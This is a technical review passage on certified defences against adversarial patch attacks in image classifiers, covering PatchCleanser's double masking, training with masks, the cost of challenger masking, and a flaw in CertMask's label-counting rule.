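Xiang and colleagues ran double masking on three classifiers. ResNet is a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square blocks and uses attention to combine information across all of them. ResMLP also works on blocks but combines them with simpler layers. By default, they trained all three on pictures with random squares blanked out, which makes a classifier more tolerant of masks.

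Each test used 36 masks and one square patch that could have any content and sit anywhere in the image. On ImageNet, the patch covered 1%, 2% or 3% of the image. The other main test sets were ImageNette, which consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-10, whose images were enlarged to 224×224 pixels.

For comparison they ran earlier defences at the settings recommended in the original papers. One version of PatchGuard used BagNet, a variant of ResNet with small receptive fields, and another used the vertical bands of Levine and Feizi. BagCert and Clipped BagNet also build on BagNet. BagCert takes a majority vote over the features, while Clipped BagNet caps how large any feature can become. (BagCert's code was not public, so its developers supplied the figures.)

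Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | ImageNet, 1% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch | ImageNet, 3% patch | ImageNette, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ViT | 84.1 / 66.4 | 83.9 / 62.1 | 83.8 / 59.0 | 99.6 / 96.4 | 98.7 / 89.1 |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.7 / 58.4 | 81.6 / 53.0 | 81.4 / 50.0 | 99.6 / 94.4 | 97.8 / 78.8 |
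| PatchCleanser, ResMLP | 79.6 / 58.4 | 79.4 / 53.8 | 79.3 / 50.7 | 99.3 / 95.3 | 97.0 / 78.0 |
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 55.1 / 32.3 | 54.6 / 26.0 | 54.1 / 19.7 | 95.0 / 86.7 | 83.9 / 47.3 |
| BagCert | 45.3 / 27.8 | 45.3 / 22.7 | 45.3 / 18.0 | none | 86.0 / 60.0 |
| PatchGuard, bands | 44.1 / 19.7 | 43.6 / 15.7 | 43.0 / 12.5 | 92.1 / 79.9 | 84.6 / 57.7 |
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4 / 17.7 | 44.4 / 14.0 | 44.4 / 11.2 | 92.1 / 79.1 | 83.9 / 56.2 |
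| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 / 13.4 | 49.5 / 7.1 | 49.5 / 3.1 | 94.9 / 60.9 | 84.2 / 9.3 |

The undefended ViT labels 84.8% of the ImageNet images correctly, so defending against the 2% patch lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with ViT certifies a larger share of images than any of the earlier defences labels correctly without an attack.

PatchCleanser also loses less certified accuracy as the patch grows. When the patch goes from 1% to 3% of the image, certified accuracy falls by about a ninth for PatchCleanser with ViT, and by more than a third for PatchGuard with BagNet. The mask formulas help explain this. The patch nearly triples in area, from 23×23 to 39×39 pixels, but with 36 masks, the area of each mask only has to grow by about half, from 56×56 to 69×69.

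On ImageNette, PatchCleanser leads PatchGuard by only about ten points. The dataset's ten classes are so different that a small part of the image is usually enough to tell them apart. ImageNet results are therefore better for comparing two defences, because the differences there can be larger.

### The images without a certificate

With ViT and the 2% patch, PatchCleanser correctly labels but can't certify about 10,900 of the 50,000 ImageNet images (21.8%). For each of these, at least one of the 666 masked copies gets a wrong label.

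Small objects are a large part of the problem. Xiang and colleagues measured how much of each picture the labelled objects take up and found that certified accuracy generally rises with object size. A 32×32 patch can completely cover a small object, and no defence can recover what the patch has hidden. (A defence might still guess the label from the background.)

The results also vary greatly between classes. PatchCleanser certifies every test picture of a hamster, an African hunting dog or a field of rapeseed, but only 4% of the pictures labelled "Appenzeller" or "screen". Object size explains only some of this variation, and Xiang and colleagues leave the rest to future work. One likely reason is that ImageNet has classes for several other Swiss mountain dogs that look much like the Appenzeller, and has a "monitor" class as well as "screen". When two labels already score almost equally,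 masking a small detail may change the prediction. The overall 62.1% may be a poor guide for a system that handles only a few classes, and it would be better to certify test images of those classes separately.

### One defence, several percentages

The PatchCleanser paper reports certified accuracies for ViT against the 2% patch on ImageNet of 62.1% on all 50,000 validation images, 62.2% on 5,000 of them, 63.6% on 1,000 and 63.2% on 500. Each figure is exact for the images tested. As estimates for other images of the same kind, they have 95% margins of error of roughly 0.4, 1.3, 3 and 4 points respectively, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. A claimed two-point improvement on 500 images would be very weak evidence that a defence is better.

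The PatchCURE paper reports a certified robust accuracy of 61.1% for PatchCleanser, compared with 62.1% in the earlier paper, and a clean accuracy of 82.5% instead of 83.9%. The method and the patch are the same in both papers, but the training data differ. The ViT in the earlier paper was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, before it was trained on the usual 1,000 classes. The PatchCURE paper uses only the standard ImageNet training set, to compare defences fairly. The 61.1% is therefore comparable with the other results in the PatchCURE paper, and the 62.1% with those in the table above.

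### How much of the gain comes from the classifier

In the table, PatchCleanser uses a different procedure from the earlier defences and also runs on a better network. Separating the effects of these two changes requires running an older procedure on the better network.

In their 2025 paper on CostCert, a voting-based defence, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the version of PatchGuard that classifies vertical bands, replacing its ResNet with a ViT of the same type and size as PatchCleanser's. Against the 2% patch on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 43.6% to 68.9% and certified accuracy from 15.7% to 43.5%. The new classifier and its training on bands thus raised certified accuracy by almost 28 points, while the rest of the procedure stayed much the same.

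If PatchGuard had been tested with ViT in 2022, PatchCleanser's lead would have been 18.6 points instead of 36.1. So about half of the original gap came from the network PatchGuard used.

The PatchCURE paper compares three other defences that adapt Levine and Feizi's voting to ViT: Smoothed ViT, ViP and ECViT. Their results fall in the same range. The table below lists them with the results already given, all for the 2% patch on ImageNet. The last column divides certified accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives the share of correctly labelled images that also have a certificate.

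| Defence | Procedure | Classifier | Clean | Certified | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, bands | voting | ResNet | 43.6% | 15.7% | 36% |
| PatchGuard, bands, rebuilt in 2025 | voting | ViT | 68.9% | 43.5% | 63% |
| Smoothed ViT | voting | ViT | 73.2% | 38.2% | 52% |
| ViP | voting | ViT | 75.8% | 40.4% | 53% |
| ECViT | voting | ViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 53% |
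| PatchCleanser | masking | ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% | 65% |
| PatchCleanser, standard training data | masking | ViT | 82.5% | 61.1% | 74% |
| PatchCleanser, extra training data | masking | ViT | 83.9% | 62.1% | 74% |

These rows are not a controlled experiment. Xiang and colleagues copied the accuracies of ViP and ECViT from the original papers because the code was not public, and the models were trained differently. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues list ViP at 70.8% clean and 41.4% certified accuracy. They also measured VOT-CrossCert, a voting-based defence from 2024, at 71.4% and 41.2%. Still, discrepancies of a point or two in certified accuracy matter little when the gap is almost twenty points.

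PatchCleanser certifies 53.0% with a ResNet, more than any of the voting-based defences do with a ViT, which is good evidence that the procedure matters too.

The most likely reason PatchCleanser certifies more images than the rebuilt PatchGuard is that its classifier uses more of each image. Each vote in the rebuilt PatchGuard uses a band 19 pixels wide, about 8% of the image, while PatchCleanser leaves at least 84% visible even with two masks in place. This improves clean accuracy, but higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. The rebuilt PatchGuard certifies 63% of the images it labels correctly. At that ratio, even with PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of 83.9%, it would certify about 53% of all images, nine points less than PatchCleanser.

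Certified accuracy also falls when the masks hide more of the image. With only four masks, a pair of which can hide 63% of the image, PatchCleanser with ViT still has a clean accuracy of 82.7% but certifies only 44.3% of test images, barely more than the rebuilt PatchGuard.

### What counts as a strong classifier

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but one that is accurate on ordinary images may still yield few certificates. Saxena and colleagues used PatchCleanser with a ResNet-50 that labelled 99.2% of clean German road signs correctly but had not been trained on masked images, and they could certify only 4.8% of the signs. With a smaller network that had 97.9% clean accuracy, they could certify 1.7%.

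The original paper reports a similar case on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Inside PatchCleanser, a ResNet without mask training had a clean accuracy of 96.6% but a certified accuracy of only 0.9%. ViT had a higher certified accuracy, 18.4%, with almost the same clean accuracy. As with road signs, a small part of the image can decide a digit's label, so an 8 with its left side covered may well pass for a 3.

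Even on ImageNet, clean accuracy does not reliably predict certified accuracy. Without mask training, ResNet and ViT differed by 2.5 points in clean accuracy inside PatchCleanser (81.1% and 83.6%) but by 17.8 points in certified accuracy (41.6% and 59.4%). Xiang and colleagues attribute this to ViT's greater tolerance of hidden pixels, which other researchers had already observed. The same tolerance would help explain why ViT improved the voting-based defences so much, since they classify narrow bands of an image with nearly everything else hidden.

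So the original explanation needs two changes. A good part of the gain came from a classifier that older procedures could also have used. And PatchCleanser needs a classifier that is right even under the worst pair of masks, which ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure. Anyone choosing between two classifiers for this defence should run the two-mask check on both.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

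The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack shows how much is still unknown about a defence. In the experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images described earlier, certified accuracy was 63.6% and accuracy under attack was 69.9%.

Xiang and colleagues ran the same experiment on two easier collections, and there the range is narrower:

| Test set | Undefended ViT, lighter attack | Undefended ViT, stronger attack | PatchCleanser, lighter attack | PatchCleanser, stronger attack | PatchCleanser, certified |
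|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.7% | 0% | 77.2% | 69.9% | 63.6% |
| ImageNette | 7.0% | 0% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 0% | 96.4% | 93.7% | 90.2% |

PatchCleanser's robustness is in doubt for at most 2% of ImageNette images, so a defender would learn little more about it by developing better attacks.

Saxena and colleagues also attacked their 99.2%-accurate traffic-sign network with patches, using 100 optimisation steps at one random location per image. PatchCleanser without mask training labelled 74.6% of the attacked signs correctly, and its certified accuracy was 4.8%. Its accuracy against the best attack could be anywhere between those two numbers, a range so wide that it is almost useless.

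Under the same attack, the network scored 76.6% without any defence and 74.6% with PatchCleanser. The attack was weak, and double masking slightly lowered accuracy because the network often misclassified signs when a mask covered the symbol. If Saxena and colleagues had reported only PatchCleanser's accuracy under attack, a reader might have concluded that the defence was working. Such a figure needs at least the undefended model's score for comparison. In the ImageNet experiment, the undefended model scored close to zero, so that attack was strong enough to defeat the original classifier.

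### What it costs to return a label

Xiang and colleagues also tested Minority Reports, the masking defence that may raise an alarm instead of giving an answer. They used ViT and the same masks as for PatchCleanser. Against the 2% patch on ImageNet, Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of 74.3%, about 12 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how much accuracy is lost in pursuing the harder goal. In the strict form described in the PatchCURE paper, Minority Reports returns a label only if all the one-mask predictions agree, and otherwise raises an alarm. A clean image gets the right label exactly when every one-mask prediction is right, which is also the condition for its certificate. Clean and certified accuracy must therefore be equal, and the PatchCURE paper lists 74.3% for both.

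ViT gives the right label under each mask on its own for 74.3% of the images, and under every pair of masks for 62.1%. Requiring the defence to return a label every time therefore lowers the share of certified images by 12.2 percentage points.

But the strict form of Minority Reports gives up accuracy on unattacked images to get its certificates. It raises a false alarm or gives a wrong label on about a quarter of them, while PatchCleanser mislabels 16%. When Xiang and colleagues loosened the rule until clean accuracy reached about 84%, Minority Reports certified around 60% of the images, much the same as PatchCleanser. At that setting, allowing alarms doesn't visibly improve either percentage. The strict setting makes more sense where a false alarm does little harm and a wrong label is dangerous. ViP also has a detection version, and at 74.6% it is level with strict Minority Reports.

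### The baseline in 2025 and 2026

The PatchCleanser figures date from 2022, and the main ones come from a ViT with about 87 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger classifier would probably raise the figures somewhat. In one PatchCURE configuration, switching from ViT-Base to ViT-Large raised certified accuracy from 44.2% to 47.7%.

The procedure itself has lasted better. CertMask (Lyu et al., November 2025) calls PatchCleanser the state of the art, and Saxena et al. still use it as their baseline in November 2026. MRCert (Zhou et al., 2026) instead names PatchCURE as the best masking-based defence. PatchCURE settles the label with the same double masking and includes PatchCleanser as a special case, so the papers disagree less than they seem to. In MRCert's tests, PatchCURE reached 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy against the 2% patch. The certified accuracy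 is below PatchCleanser's 61.1%, probably because the tests used one of the PatchCURE settings that give up some certificates for speed.

Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask, with a single round of masks, improves on PatchCleanser's certified accuracy by up to 13.4 points. As we saw, however, the paper's theorems do not rule out attacks that defeat CertMask's rule for choosing the label. The size of the gain is also suspicious, because a one-round defence can check only the predictions under single masks, and the results for Minority Reports show that this easier condition alone raises the certified share on ImageNet by about 12 points. For Minority Reports, those extra points certify only "the right label or an alarm". Until someone proves that CertMask's rule always picks the right label from the same predictions, PatchCleanser's 62.1% remains the safer number to compare against.

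## Training the classifier to withstand masks

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the base classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, so one wrong answer among the 666 masked copies costs the image its certificate. For a test set of $N$ images, certified accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \; \min_{M_0, M_1 \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x \odot M_0 \odot M_1) = y\big],$$

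where the bracket counts as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, this figure can be far lower than the classifier's average accuracy on masked images. A classifier could label more than 99.8% of all masked copies correctly and still certify nothing, if it got just one copy of each image wrong.

Better training can raise certified accuracy without any change to the defence. The theorem's guarantee holds for every image that passes the two-mask check, however the classifier was trained.

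### Why a black square misleads a classifier

A mask hides part of the picture and adds a black square. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show that the added squares can themselves cause many of a classifier's errors. They divided ImageNet pictures into blocks of 16×16 pixels, blacked out more and more of them, and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. The prediction often changed even when they blacked out the least relevant blocks first. The wrong predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", apparently because the network treated the pattern of black squares as part of the scene. With a quarter of the picture blacked out, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the object.

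A small ViT's predictions stayed the same much longer. But in the main experiments, Jain and colleagues deleted the blocks from the ViT's input instead of painting them black, which is possible because a ViT processes a picture as separate blocks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also favours deletion for this reason. PatchCleanser paints its masks black for every classifier, and only four of its 36 standard masks, those in the corners, line up with a ViT's 16×16 blocks. The ViT's advantage may therefore be smaller in PatchCleanser than in these experiments.

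When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on pictures with a random half of the blocks missing, the ResNet became much steadier and the ViT hardly changed. Much of the ResNet's trouble with masks therefore seems to come from being trained only on unmasked pictures.

### Random Cutout

In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues trained their classifiers with Cutout, an existing technique that blanks out random squares in the training pictures and leaves the labels unchanged. They placed two 128×128-pixel squares on each 224×224 picture. A square's centre can fall anywhere in the picture, so part of the square may lie outside it. If all centres are equally likely, each square hides about 24% of the picture on average, three times as much as one of the defence's 36 masks.

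The table shows certified accuracy, in per cent, without and with Cutout. The patch covers 2% of the image on ImageNet, ImageNette and Flowers-102 (a set of flower photographs in 102 classes), and 2.4% on the other datasets.

| Test set | ResNet | ViT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6 → 53.0 | 59.4 → 62.1 | 53.1 → 53.8 |
| ImageNette | 88.1 → 94.4 | 94.2 → 96.4 | 91.3 → 95.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0 → 84.8 | 96.3 → 98.0 | 60.3 → 79.2 |
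| CIFAR-10 | 39.4 → 78.8 | 77.5 → 89.1 | 62.0 → 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8 → 53.6 | 54.2 → 69.2 | 32.6 → 50.6 |
| SVHN | 0.9 → 65.3 | 18.4 → 71.7 | 8.8 → 57.0 |

Training with Cutout doubled the ResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and made a useless defence fairly good on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On ImageNet, ViT gained less than three points and ResMLP less than one. Xiang and colleagues attribute these small gains partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet.

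The defence's clean accuracy also rose in most cases, for example from 94.3% to 97.8% with the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Double masking never classifies the unmasked image, so a classifier that is more accurate on masked images also makes fewer mistakes when there is no attack.

The ResNet gained more than the ViT on all six test sets, as the experiments by Jain and colleagues would suggest. But the ViT gained 53 points on SVHN, which is hard to explain by black squares alone. Ordinary training probably lets a network rely on one clue per digit. For example, it can recognise a 2 by its flat base, and only has to learn the curve at the top if a square sometimes hides the base.

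Random masking has remained the usual training method. Lyu and colleagues still trained with PatchCleanser's version of Cutout in November 2025. For PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues masked the network's internal features during training instead of the pixels, because PatchCURE applies its masks to those features.

### Training on the hardest masks

Random squares are often easy to cope with, whereas the certificate depends on the worst pair of masks. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, noticed that classifiers trained with Cutout still mislabelled some masked pictures in which the object was plainly recognisable. They therefore proposed training on the pair of masks that gives the classifier the most trouble:

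$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{M_0, M_1 \in \mathcal{M}} \; \ell\big(F_\theta(x \odot M_0 \odot M_1),\, y\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\ell$ for its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. The loss is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong.

Finding the worst pair exactly takes 45 classifier runs from a set of 9 masks, or 666 from a set of 36, for each training picture on each pass through the data. With 36 masks, ten passes through ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures would need about 8.7 billion runs.

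Greedy Cutout, the method Saha and colleagues recommend, chooses two masks one at a time. It first tries every mask alone and keeps the one with the highest loss. With that mask in place, it tries each of the others as the second and again keeps the one with the highest loss. This takes 9 + 8 = 17 runs with 9 masks, or 36 + 35 = 71 with 36.

A further version uses the geometry of the masks. For a 3% patch, the 9 large masks measure 100×100 pixels with a stride of 62, and the 36 small ones measure 69×69 with a stride of 31. Because the large stride is twice the small one, four small masks fill each large mask. The search finds the worst of the nine large masks, then the worst of the four small masks inside it, and repeats both steps with that small mask in place. This takes 13 runs per round, or 26 in all, which is 96% fewer than 666. It also produces two training pictures, one with a pair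 of large masks and one with a pair of small ones.

The greedy search can miss the worst pair of masks. In a photograph of two dogs, hiding either dog may do little harm, so the search may start with a mask somewhere else and never try the pair that hides both. In practice this seems to matter little. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 36 masks, the 71-run greedy search led to a certified accuracy of 84.9% and the full search to 85.1%. With ViT, the greedy search led to 91.8% and the full search to only 89.5%, possibly because the worst pairs often hide the whole object and leave nothing to learn from.

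The next table gives certified accuracy with 36 masks. It includes two figures for random Cutout, one from the PatchCleanser paper and one from Saha and colleagues, who trained their own models for comparison. The last column is for the 26-run search.

| Test set and patch | Classifier | Cutout, PatchCleanser paper | Cutout, Saha and colleagues | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | ViT | 62.1% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
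| ImageNet, 2% | ResNet | 53.0% | 54.3% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, 3% | ViT | 59.0% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, 3% | ResNet | 50.0% | 50.9% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ViT | 89.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ResNet | 78.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | ViT | 71.7% | 67.5% | 76.8% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | ResNet | 65.3% | 55.5% | 67.5% |

Greedy Cutout is ahead in every row, but by how much depends on the baseline. For the ResNet on SVHN, it gains 12 points over the Cutout model that Saha and colleagues trained, but only about 2 over the one in the PatchCleanser paper. It also lowers ViT's clean accuracy on ImageNet by about one point. Against a 1% patch, ViT gained just 0.4 points of certified accuracy and lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy, which hardly seems worth the extra computation. Against the same patch, the ResNet gained 4.7 points of certified accuracy and lost only 0.3 points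 of clean accuracy.

Saha and colleagues also found that simply training on the masks the defence will use doesn't help. With random pairs from the defence's own mask sets, ViT certified 58.3% on ImageNet against the 3% patch, compared with 58.1% for Cutout, and the ResNet certified 50.3%, compared with 50.9%. Masking the region that had most influenced the classifier's answer brought the ResNet to only 51.1%, compared with 56.6% for Greedy Cutout, so the gain comes from choosing masks by their loss.

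*PatchDEMUX* repeats the comparison for images with several labels. Both forms of Cutout raised certified average precision by 6 to 7 points, and the greedy form did almost a point better than the random one. As in most of the results above, training with any masks at all brought the larger part of the improvement.

### Traffic signs

Ordinary training fails especially badly on traffic signs. Saxena and colleagues tested 2,000 signs, including 651 speed limits. PatchCleanser with their smaller network, trained in the ordinary way, certified none of the speed limits, because a single mask can hide the digits.

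To help the classifier withstand masks, the training procedure covers each picture with a random pair of the defence's own 36 masks. The training data are 26,640 pictures in 43 classes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The procedure draws one mask uniformly from the whole set. It draws the other from the 16 masks in the middle of the grid half of the time, and from the whole set otherwise. No picture used in this training shows a complete sign.

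The table compares this "mask-aware" training with ordinary training for both networks, a small one with five convolutional layers and a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. The last two columns give accuracy on signs with an adversarial patch. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Training | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
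| Small network | ordinary | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network | mask-aware | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50 | mask-aware | 97.9 without defence, 93.7 with | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy by more than 50 points for both networks. Double masking, which had slightly lowered accuracy on patched signs before this training, now raised it by 11 points for the small network and 5 for the ResNet-50. For the defended ResNet-50, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack shrank from 70 points to 26.

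This is still the weak attack described earlier, aimed at the undefended network, and a patch designed to defeat double masking would probably do more damage. The defence also increases errors on clean signs. The ordinary, undefended ResNet-50 mislabels 0.8% of them, while the mask-aware one inside PatchCleanser mislabels 6.3%. Nearly all the signs a car passes have no adversarial patch, so these extra errors could easily matter more than the certificates.

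The study's main weakness is its baseline. The version it calls the original PatchCleanser uses a network trained without masks, although PatchCleanser's default recipe includes Cutout. The 55-point gain for the ResNet-50 therefore shows that a sign classifier needs some training with masks, but not that it needs this kind. Two results suggest that plain Cutout would have done nearly as well. It lifted a ResNet on SVHN from 0.9% to 65.3%, and Saha and colleagues found no benefit in taking random masks from the defence's own set.

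The bias towards the centre, which Cutout lacks, is mild. Under uniform sampling, 21% of training pictures would have at least one of the four masks that cover the very centre, and the bias raises this to 27%. Saxena and colleagues did not train a model without the bias, so its effect is unknown.

They also acknowledge that they trained each model only once, added the patches digitally instead of photographing real stickers, and used 2,000 of the 12,630 test pictures. With that many pictures, the 60.0% has a margin of error of about two points, which is too small to explain the gain.

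### What training cannot mend

Even with Cutout, PatchCleanser with ViT fails to certify 38% of ImageNet's validation images. Many of these images show small objects, and the certified share ranges from 4% to 100% across classes. Whether better training would help depends on how much evidence for the right label remains visible in the masked copies that the classifier mislabels.

Some mask will completely hide any object no larger than the patch, but the attacker could also hide that object with the patch. Two neighbouring masks can hide larger objects. Together they span 97×64 pixels, and some such pair will completely hide any object up to 65 pixels wide and 32 high, wherever it is. The patch could cover only about half of an object that size, so the image may well be safe from every real attack, but it loses its certificate unless the classifier can guess the label from the background.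 Using more and smaller masks does not solve this, because any covering set must contain a mask that hides a patch over the left half of a 64×32 object and a mask that hides a patch over the right half, and together these hide the whole object.

Training helps when the masks leave enough of the object to recognise. Saha and colleagues show some pictures in which two masks hide the object beyond recognition, and others in which the masks leave clear clues that a classifier trained with Greedy Cutout used but one trained with Cutout missed. They don't say how common each case is. A defender can roughly estimate this by looking through the masked test images that the classifier gets wrong and counting those in which a person can still name the object.

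Mask training may also do little for classes that overlap, such as "screen" and "monitor", because the classifier is close to guessing between them even on unmasked images.

Training on copies that hide everything relevant also carries a risk. The label stays the same, so the classifier can lower its loss only by learning what usually surrounds the object. If the digits on a speed limit sign are hidden, for example, it could learn to guess the limit from the type of road in the background. Such guesses may often be right on test pictures from the same roads as the training pictures, and correct guesses count towards certified accuracy like any other right answer. On other roads, the classifier could certify a far smaller share of signs than it does on the test set.

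## Settling the label with fewer model runs

With its default 36 masks, PatchCleanser takes about 40 times as long as the classifier it protects. Xiang and colleagues timed it on ImageNet, processing one image at a time on a single graphics card. The undefended ViT took 16.7 ms per image, and the defended ViT averaged 672.4 ms. The ratio was similar for ResNet and ResMLP.

The simplest way to save time is to use fewer masks. Going from 36 masks to four cuts the average time to 78.8 ms, but it also lowers certified accuracy against the 2% patch from 62.2% to 44.3%. Clean accuracy barely changes, from 83.8% to 82.7%, so a defender who looks only at ordinary test results would not notice the loss in certified accuracy. The four-mask setting still certifies far more images than PatchGuard with BagNet, which takes 44.2 ms and certifies 26.0%. The defences that vote on vertical bands take nearly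 five seconds per image, longer than either mask setting.

Round one takes up most of the 672 ms. If a masked image takes as long to classify as an unmasked one, the 36 runs in that round take about 600 ms, which leaves about 70 ms for round two. An attack that forced all 666 runs would take about 11 seconds of processing on the same card for one image.

Xiang and colleagues suggest spreading the masked copies over several graphics cards or, for video, defending only some of the frames. Neither reduces the number of runs per defended image.

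### Challenger masking

An appendix to the PatchCleanser paper describes a second procedure, challenger masking, with a much better worst case. It settles disagreements by comparing two masks at a time:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the results, as in double masking. If all the predictions agree, return that label and stop.
2. Otherwise pick one mask at random as the candidate.
3. Pick at random a mask whose label differs from the candidate's. This is the challenger. Apply both masks together and classify the image once.
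4. If the result is the challenger's label, drop the candidate and make the challenger the new candidate. If it is anything else, drop the challenger.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the remaining masks have the same label, and return it.

In the six-pixel strip with the weak patch, masks A and B give "dog", C gives "cat", and only A hides the patch. Suppose C is the first candidate and B challenges it. B and C together leave the patch visible and give "cat", so the defence drops B, although B's label was right. Then A challenges C, and together they give "dog", so the defence drops C and returns "dog".

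Two-mask correctness is still enough for the guarantee. Let $M^*$ be a mask that hides the patch. The prediction under $M^*$ is the true label $y$, with or without a second mask, and the procedure compares $M^*$ only with masks that gave a wrong label. If $M^*$ is the candidate, the pair gives $y$, which differs from the challenger's label, so the procedure discards the challenger. If $M^*$ is the challenger, the pair gives the challenger's own label, so the procedure discards the candidate. $M^*$ therefore remains to the end, when all remaining masks share its label, $y$. The random choices affect only the order of the comparisons.

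Each comparison takes one run and removes one mask, so $N$ masks need at most $N-1$ comparisons after the first $N$ runs. The total is at most $2N-1$ runs, a bound that grows linearly with the number of masks.

| Masks | Double masking, most runs | Challenger masking, most runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 45 | 17 |
| 36 | 666 | 71 |
| 144 | 10,440 | 287 |

With 36 masks, an attacker could therefore make challenger masking take a little over a second, compared with 11 seconds for double masking. If a strong patch turns 35 of the 36 predictions to "cat", both procedures need 71 runs. On a clean image with one dissenter, challenger masking often needs only 37 runs, because a single comparison can remove the dissenter.

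Both procedures have the same certification condition, so their certified accuracy is the same. Certifying a test set is no faster, because the tester still has to check every pair of masks. Zhou and colleagues put the time for PatchCleanser on the full ImageNet validation set at 38 to 40 hours, or nearly three seconds per image.

Challenger masking has slightly lower clean accuracy than double masking. Double masking accepts a minority label only if the mask that produced it gives the same label with every second mask added. In challenger masking, several masks with the same wrong label can eliminate the majority between them. Suppose that on a clean picture of a cat, masks 1, 2 and 3 give "cat" and masks 4 and 5 give "dog". Mask 4 eliminates masks 1 and 3 but loses to mask 2, which mask 5 then eliminates. Only "dog" is left, so the defence returns it. Mask 5 was never compared with mask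 1, which was already out. If it would have lost that comparison, neither "dog" mask passes the second round of double masking, which returns "cat".

If a mask keeps its label under every second mask, no comparison can remove it, and both procedures return its label. The two procedures can differ only on images like this one, where no mask does so. Double masking then returns the majority label, which is usually right on a clean image, while challenger masking returns a label that may depend on the random order. A defender could start with double masking and switch to challenger masking when there are many dissenters. The certificate would still hold, because both procedures return the true label for a certified image.

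### CertMask: many masks, one round

CertMask, which Lyu and colleagues released in November 2025, dispenses with second masks altogether. It places the masks so densely that every possible patch lies inside at least $k$ of them. (In this section $k$ is the number of masks that hide a given patch, and no longer the number of masks per side.) The designer writes $k$ as a product $a \times b$ and moves the masks in steps of $(m-p)/a$ pixels horizontally and $(m-p)/b$ vertically, where $m$ is the side of the mask and $p$ the side of the patch. On a square image $n$ pixels wide, this takes

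$$N = \left\lceil \frac{a\,n}{m-p} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{b\,n}{m-p} \right\rceil$$

masks. A mask that runs over one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge.

The defence classifies each one-masked image once. If all the predictions agree, it returns the shared label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The idea seems to be that $k$ of the masked images are free of the patch and give the true label, while the attacker changes the predictions on all the others.

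Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy with ViT on ImageNet against the 2% patch. The certified figure is 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's. They advertise this gain, but their results include larger ones, up to 18.5 points for ResNet against a 3% patch. The gains with ViT are smaller on the easier test sets, at 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNette.

The paper also presents CertMask as much faster because its number of model runs grows only linearly with the number of masks, but it uses far more masks than double masking. The 75.5% comes from 48×48 masks with $k = 3 \times 2 = 6$, for which the formula gives $42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$ masks. CertMask needs 1,176 runs for every image, attacked or not, while double masking with 36 masks usually needs 36 and never more than 666. Lyu and colleagues give no running times. At the 16.7 ms per run that ViT took in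 the PatchCleanser tests, 1,176 runs would take about 20 seconds. Even with $k = 1$, the formula gives 196 masks.

### An attack on the counting rule

Even the weak patch on the six-pixel strip defeats CertMask's rule. Every patch on the strip lies inside at least one of the three masks, so $k = 1$. The label "cat" appears exactly once, under mask C, so the rule returns "cat" instead of "dog".

The full-sized version has the same flaw. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a dog correctly under each of the 1,176 masks, and an attacker then adds a patch that exactly six of the masks fully cover. Those six predictions stay "dog" whatever the attacker does. If the attacker changes all the others to "cat", "dog" appears exactly six times and the rule works. But if the attacker leaves one of the others unchanged, "dog" appears seven times and "cat" 1,169 times. No label appears exactly six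 times, so the defence falls back on the majority label, "cat".

An attacker can also succeed by changing only a few predictions. If six of the uncovered predictions become "cat" and the other 1,170 stay "dog", the rule returns "cat" because that label appears exactly six times.

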